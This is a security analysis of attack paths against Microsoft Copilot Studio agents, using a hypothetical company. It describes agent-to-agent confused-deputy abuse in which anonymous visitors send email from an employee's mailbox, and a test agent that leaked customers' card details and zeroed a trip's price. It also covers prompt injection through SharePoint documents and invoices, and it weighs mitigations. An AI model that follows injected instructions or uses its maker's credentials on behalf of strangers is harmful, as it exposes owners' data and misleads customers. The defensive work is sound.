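| Marketing agent to language model | The platform's own | Global Secure Access doesn't filter model calls |
| Marketing agent to help-desk agent | No employee's | Both agents are in one environment, so tenant rules don't apply |
| Help-desk agent to email connector | The help-desk agent's | The data policy allows the email action |
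| Email connector to mail service | The builder's login | Global Secure Access allows the mail service |
| Mail service to customer | The builder's mailbox | None of Alder's agent rules apply |

The call from one agent to the other is the least certain step. Microsoft says that, depending on how the agents authenticate people, the called agent may need to be shared with the calling agent's users, so an anonymous visitor might not reach it. Zenity Labs warns that an unauthenticated agent could open the email tool to anyone on the internet, but describes this as a possibility. Alder should use a harmless tool to test whether the call works for an anonymous visitor.

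If the call goes through, every later rule works as designed. The data policy allows email because the help-desk agent needs it to send tracking numbers. The mail service accepts the builder's login because it is valid. But none of these rules checks whether the person who made the request owns the account that sends the email, so a stranger can send email from an employee's mailbox without breaking any of them.

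This can happen without anyone at Alder making an obvious mistake. The help-desk agent's builder set it up to use her login for requests from colleagues and left the connection setting on. The marketing agent's maker, a colleague with access to the help-desk agent, connected the two to give the public delivery dates. Microsoft instructs makers whose agents use maker credentials to put them on an authenticated channel, and the help-desk agent's builder did so by using Teams, which requires a sign-in. But the connection also lets people reach her agent through the marketing agent, which doesn't require one.

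### What Zenity Labs demonstrated

Zenity Labs built a customer-support agent that could send email from its owner's mailbox. The researchers then connected a second agent to it and used that agent to send emails that appeared to come from the owner. They suggest that a departing employee or someone with a guest account could do the same.

| What Zenity Labs reported | Whether it still holds |
|---|---|
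| Connections are on by default | Yes, as of April 2026 |
| All other agents in the environment can connect | Only if their makers own the called agent or have access through sharing |
| Owners can't see which agents have connected | Probably |
| The called agent's activity log stays empty | Unclear |

Zenity Labs is inconsistent about who can connect. It first refers to all agents in the environment, but later says someone with editor access to an agent can connect their own agent to it. Microsoft's condition is closer to the second, so a guest with no access to the help-desk agent couldn't connect to it. Microsoft doesn't specify whether permission to chat with an agent is enough. If it is, any maker in the environment could connect to an agent that Alder has shared with the whole company.

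Copilot Studio's analytics now show how often child and connected agents are called and how often those calls succeed, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*. This seems to help the owner of the calling agent, since Microsoft doesn't mention a list of callers for the agent being called. That agent's owner also can't approve callers one by one. According to a Microsoft support note, only "classic" bots, an older type, have an allowlist of callers.

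The empty log is harder to explain. According to Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, makers can see only their own conversations and cases where the agent used their credentials. This would hide many calls by other people. But Zenity Labs' test emails went out through the owner's mailbox, so the owner should arguably have seen that activity in the log.

The calling agent's log did show the call in Zenity Labs' test. Microsoft also lets makers download a record of a test conversation, including calls to connected agents. Neither record helps the help-desk agent's owner much if the calling agent belongs to an attacker. An administrator might find the connection in Dataverse, which stores each agent's definition.

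Microsoft doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Zenity Labs. *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) reported the findings in terms that could suggest an attack in progress, but it describes demonstrations and names no victim. The method worked in a researcher's environment, but the evidence doesn't show that attackers have used it. Zenity Labs has a commercial interest, because its parent company sells a product that lists connections between agents, which the Zenity Labs post advertises. That doesn't undermine the demonstration, which needed only ordinary settings.

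Zenity Labs advises companies to assume that anyone on the internet can anonymously reach any agent that allows connections. That assumption overstates the access Microsoft describes, but it's sensible when deciding which tools to give such an agent.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. The help-desk agent becomes one when it uses the builder's mailbox for a visitor.

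This can also happen with a single agent. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, gives the example of a bot that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the bot uses its maker's Jira login, guest subcontractors in Slack can get information from tickets they couldn't open themselves. BeyondTrust found that Dataverse protects stored agent data with permissions on individual rows, but those permissions don't help here because the bot reads Jira with a login that is allowed to see the tickets.

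Makers often have an understandable reason to use their own login. Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum how an agent could give colleagues data from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests. He had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. This may be harmless if every colleague is allowed to see all the data he can.

Microsoft recommends the maker's login only for low-risk tools, such as one that looks up a support team's phone number by postal code. If access should depend on who is asking, as with Alder's customer database, the tool should use that person's login.

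### Which login is the default?

Sources disagree about whose credentials a new tool uses by default. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart says Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials. BeyondTrust's own article says only that this is "often" the default. In a February 2026 security post, Microsoft says tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that the creator's credentials are the default for "certain tools".

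Current documentation resolves most of this. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* states that a new connector tool uses the end user's login unless the maker manually selects "Maker-provided credentials". Microsoft's guide to Copilot Studio's security scan gives the same default for automated workflows. This is consistent with Duffy's experience in January 2026, when he had to make the change himself.

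Maxwell-Stewart's statement is therefore too broad for connectors and workflows today. BeyondTrust may have tested an earlier version or the tools that Microsoft doesn't name. Alder should check "Credentials to use" in each tool's settings, because it can't assume that every tool is safe, and changing the default might not affect tools that makers have already set up.

The help-desk agent's builder can switch a tool from the safer option to her own login unless an administrator forbids maker credentials. The security scan warns her if she makes that switch, removes authentication or shares the agent with everyone in the company. Microsoft describes these as warnings, so Alder still depends on the builder's judgement.

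A new connector tool starts with a safe setting, but makers can change it unless administrators do extra work to prevent them. This is why Microsoft can describe agents as secure by default while Maxwell-Stewart complains that the important controls are all optional.

### When an agent's ordinary tools are enough

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which an agent did serious damage without calling another agent. The researchers built a travel agent that could book trips, send summaries and edit reservations. They stored invented customers and card details in SharePoint and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

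The agent nevertheless revealed its tools, then returned card details from three other customers' reservations. It also changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

The researchers had tried to protect the reservations by choosing an action that retrieves one record at a time, but the agent ran the action several times. Nothing checked that the reservations belonged to the person asking. The free trip had a similar cause, because the action that let customers change their travel dates could also change the price.

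A network rule would have had no reason to block any of this, since the agent used SharePoint as its makers intended.

Tenable tested an agent it had built itself and gives no success rate over repeated attempts, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks work. The two permission errors matter whatever that rate is, because if a tool can read every reservation and edit every price, the agent's instructions are the only protection.

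Tenable recommends dividing sensitive data into separate stores and limiting which fields an agent can change. Alder could also use ordinary code to get the customer's identity from a verified login and return only that customer's orders, so the model would never determine whose record to open. It could put prices in a separate table that the agent can read but not edit.

### Mistakes that network rules don't catch

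Microsoft's February 2026 post lists ten common mistakes in agents' settings. Network rules can help with two of them. An IP firewall can restrict web chat with an agent that doesn't require a login, and egress rules can block risky web requests. The table covers seven others, and the tenth concerns MCP tools.

| Mistake | Why address and tenant rules miss it | Microsoft's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an agent with the whole company | Every user has a valid account in the tenant | Limit sharing in Managed Environments |
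| Letting the model choose an email's recipient | The mail service is a permitted destination | Restrict email actions, check calls and require approval |
| Using maker credentials | The maker's login is valid | Restrict this option |
| Writing passwords or keys into an agent | The rules don't check the agent's contents | Store secrets in Azure Key Vault |
| Leaving unused agents, tools or connections in place | They keep their permissions | Review them and retire what nobody needs |
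| Giving an agent no instructions | The rules don't check what the model is told to do | Write clear instructions and use prompt-injection protections |
| Keeping an agent after its owner leaves | The agent can continue to run | Find a new owner or retire it |

These mistakes are more serious when combined. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent whose maker connects it to a company database through an MCP tool and then turns off authentication because the agent is "only" for internal use. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

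Connected agents add to the risk from unused ones. Microsoft says that people can still call a published agent that nobody has used for weeks. If its connection setting is on, another agent could call it too, using whatever login its maker left behind. Alder's marketing team might not know that the maker had left the company.

The list comes from Microsoft's experience with customers, but Microsoft doesn't say how many agents have each problem. The list also promotes Microsoft's own security products. Alder can use it to decide what to inspect, but not to predict which mistake it is most likely to find.

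### MCP tools and agents on other platforms

An MCP server offers an agent a set of tools through one connection. Copilot Studio treats the server as a connector, so administrators can block it with data policies. But an ordinary network rule that allows the server's address doesn't distinguish between its tools. If Alder's stock server offers one tool that reads stock levels and another that changes them, both use the same address, so the rule allows both.

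Microsoft warns that makers may copy MCP tools from one agent to another or leave them active after they are no longer needed. An MCP tool that uses maker credentials has the same confused-deputy problem as an ordinary connector. The server's own login to the systems behind it also matters. If Alder's server uses one database login for all requests, it can return any customer's record unless its developers make it check who is asking.

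Suppose Alder connects its help-desk agent to a carrier's agent on another platform, and an employee asks to change a parcel's delivery address. The request reaches the carrier with a credential that identifies Alder, so the carrier can confirm that Alder is a customer. But the credential may not show which employee asked or whether she is allowed to redirect parcels. Either Alder has to check her identity and permission before sending the request, or the two companies have to agree on a way to pass on her identity.

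An egress rule can limit Alder's agent to the carrier's domain, but it can't control what the carrier's agent does next, such as passing the address to a subcontractor's agent. Alder should send only the parcel number and the new address, not the rest of the conversation.

Microsoft (2025) announced a version of connected agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, starting with its Researcher agent. It allows up to ten connected agents. Administrators can manage the connections, and users can turn them on or off for each conversation. This gives users some control over which agents receive their question, but it doesn't show the called agent's owner who is using the agent.

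Software flaws can also remove the separation between agents that aren't meant to be connected. Zenity disclosed a chain of flaws in Amazon's AgentCore that it says allowed one prompt to take over every AgentCore agent in a customer's account and region. Unlike the mistakes on Microsoft's list, these flaws didn't come from a customer's configuration. The takeover Zenity describes was confined to one account and region, which is a reason to keep agents with very different permissions in separate accounts.

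### Cutting off unwanted callers

Alder can turn off the setting that lets other agents connect to its help-desk agent. Most agents don't need these connections, and staff in Teams wouldn't notice the change. Zenity Labs recommends turning the setting off before publishing any agent. Microsoft says this prevents other agents from connecting but doesn't explain what happens to existing connections, so Alder should make a test call afterwards to check.

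The weakness is that this is set separately for each agent and is on by default. If Alder relies on makers to turn it off, somebody will probably forget.

Separate environments are more dependable because Copilot Studio agents can connect this way only within the same environment. If Alder moves its marketing agent to a public-facing environment, that agent can no longer call the help-desk agent through this feature. Alder can also give the two environments different data policies and IP firewall lists. This setup requires some duplication because the marketing team would need its own delivery lookup, preferably one that returns only a delivery date. Administrators would also have to prevent makers from building another public agent in the help-desk environment.

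In that environment, Alder can limit how widely makers share agents, including how many people get access. This also reduces how many makers can connect to an agent.

### Requiring the user's own login

End-user authentication deals with the confused deputy problem more directly. If the email tool requires the user's login, an anonymous visitor can't run it, even through another agent. An employee can run it, but the email comes from her own mailbox. Alder might dislike this if customers expect messages from the help desk.

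An administrator can enforce this rule for an environment by disabling maker credentials. According to Microsoft, the change applies to every tool on every agent in the environment and may take about a minute to take effect. People who start a new conversation then have to sign in to each connected service if they haven't already. The rule also covers automated workflows and stored API keys. Alder should try it in a test environment first, because agents that run without a user will stop working.

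A notice that itelio reposted gave 30 October 2025 as the date for general availability, but a later notice gave 25 August 2026.

If Alder needs an unattended agent or a shared mailbox, it can create a dedicated account with few permissions, as Maxwell-Stewart recommends. An account that can only send from the help-desk mailbox wouldn't expose the builder's files or private email. A stranger who reached the tool could still send false messages to customers, so Alder would also need to restrict who can call the tool.

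Microsoft has also developed a check that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on maker credentials. According to itelio's copy of the announcement, the preview was due on 24 July 2026, and Microsoft (2026) planned general availability for September. The check could prevent a case like BeyondTrust's Jira bot. Neither announcement mentions connections between agents, so Alder shouldn't assume that the check covers them.

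End-user authentication doesn't stop an agent from misusing the user's own permissions. Microsoft describes an agent that reads SharePoint documents with the signed-in user's identity. A malicious colleague adds instructions to a document he is allowed to edit. When the agent processes the document, it opens a confidential file that the colleague can't read and tries to email the contents to an outside address. The user is correctly authenticated throughout but never asked the agent to open the file or send the email.

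### Checking each tool call

Microsoft's security product, Defender, can check such an action before it happens. When an agent plans to use a tool, topic or knowledge source, Copilot Studio sends Defender the proposed action and its details, including the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the action.

In the SharePoint example, Defender blocks the email after the agent has read the confidential file. In another of Microsoft's examples, an outsider sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to search the company's files, and Defender blocks the search itself. The agent's activity history records the blocked action, and the security team gets an alert.

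Unlike a firewall, Defender can check an email's recipient and the events that led to it. Microsoft doesn't explain how much of this information Defender receives when one agent calls another. To assess the visitor's bank-details email, Defender would need information showing that the request began with an anonymous person on Facebook.

Microsoft gives examples of how Defender's check should work, but no measured block rate or false-alarm rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the product's protection against prompt injection failed to stop three newly discovered attacks. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerabilities, and the researchers knew of no affected customers. Copilot Studio is a different product, but these failures give some reason for caution, and Alder shouldn't broaden an agent's permissions on the assumption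 that Defender will catch every misuse.

Fixed rules are easier to test when Alder can define the permitted action exactly. In the *Bounded Agents* tests, they stopped every attempt to steal data by email, although those tests didn't cover Copilot Studio's connected agents. Alder could use a fixed rule for a simple requirement such as "send a tracking number only to the customer on the order" and use Defender for less predictable requests.

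### Approval and inventories

If Alder requires approval for free-text emails, the approval step has to be part of the help-desk agent's email tool, because the marketing agent's maker could leave it out of that agent. An Alder employee has to give the approval. If the system asked the person chatting, the Facebook visitor could approve his own request. The employee should also see where the request came from, since the bank-details email might otherwise look ordinary.

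An inventory helps administrators find agents that need these protections. Power Platform's inventory lists agents across all environments, with their owners and signs of use. Microsoft also provides Defender queries to find maker credentials, MCP tools that use them, email to outside addresses and agents unused for 30 days. None of the queries in Microsoft's February list looks for connections between agents, the information Zenity Labs found missing.

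An agent that only other agents call might therefore look unused. Before retiring such an agent, Alder should quarantine it, which makes it unavailable without deleting it, and check whether another agent stops working.
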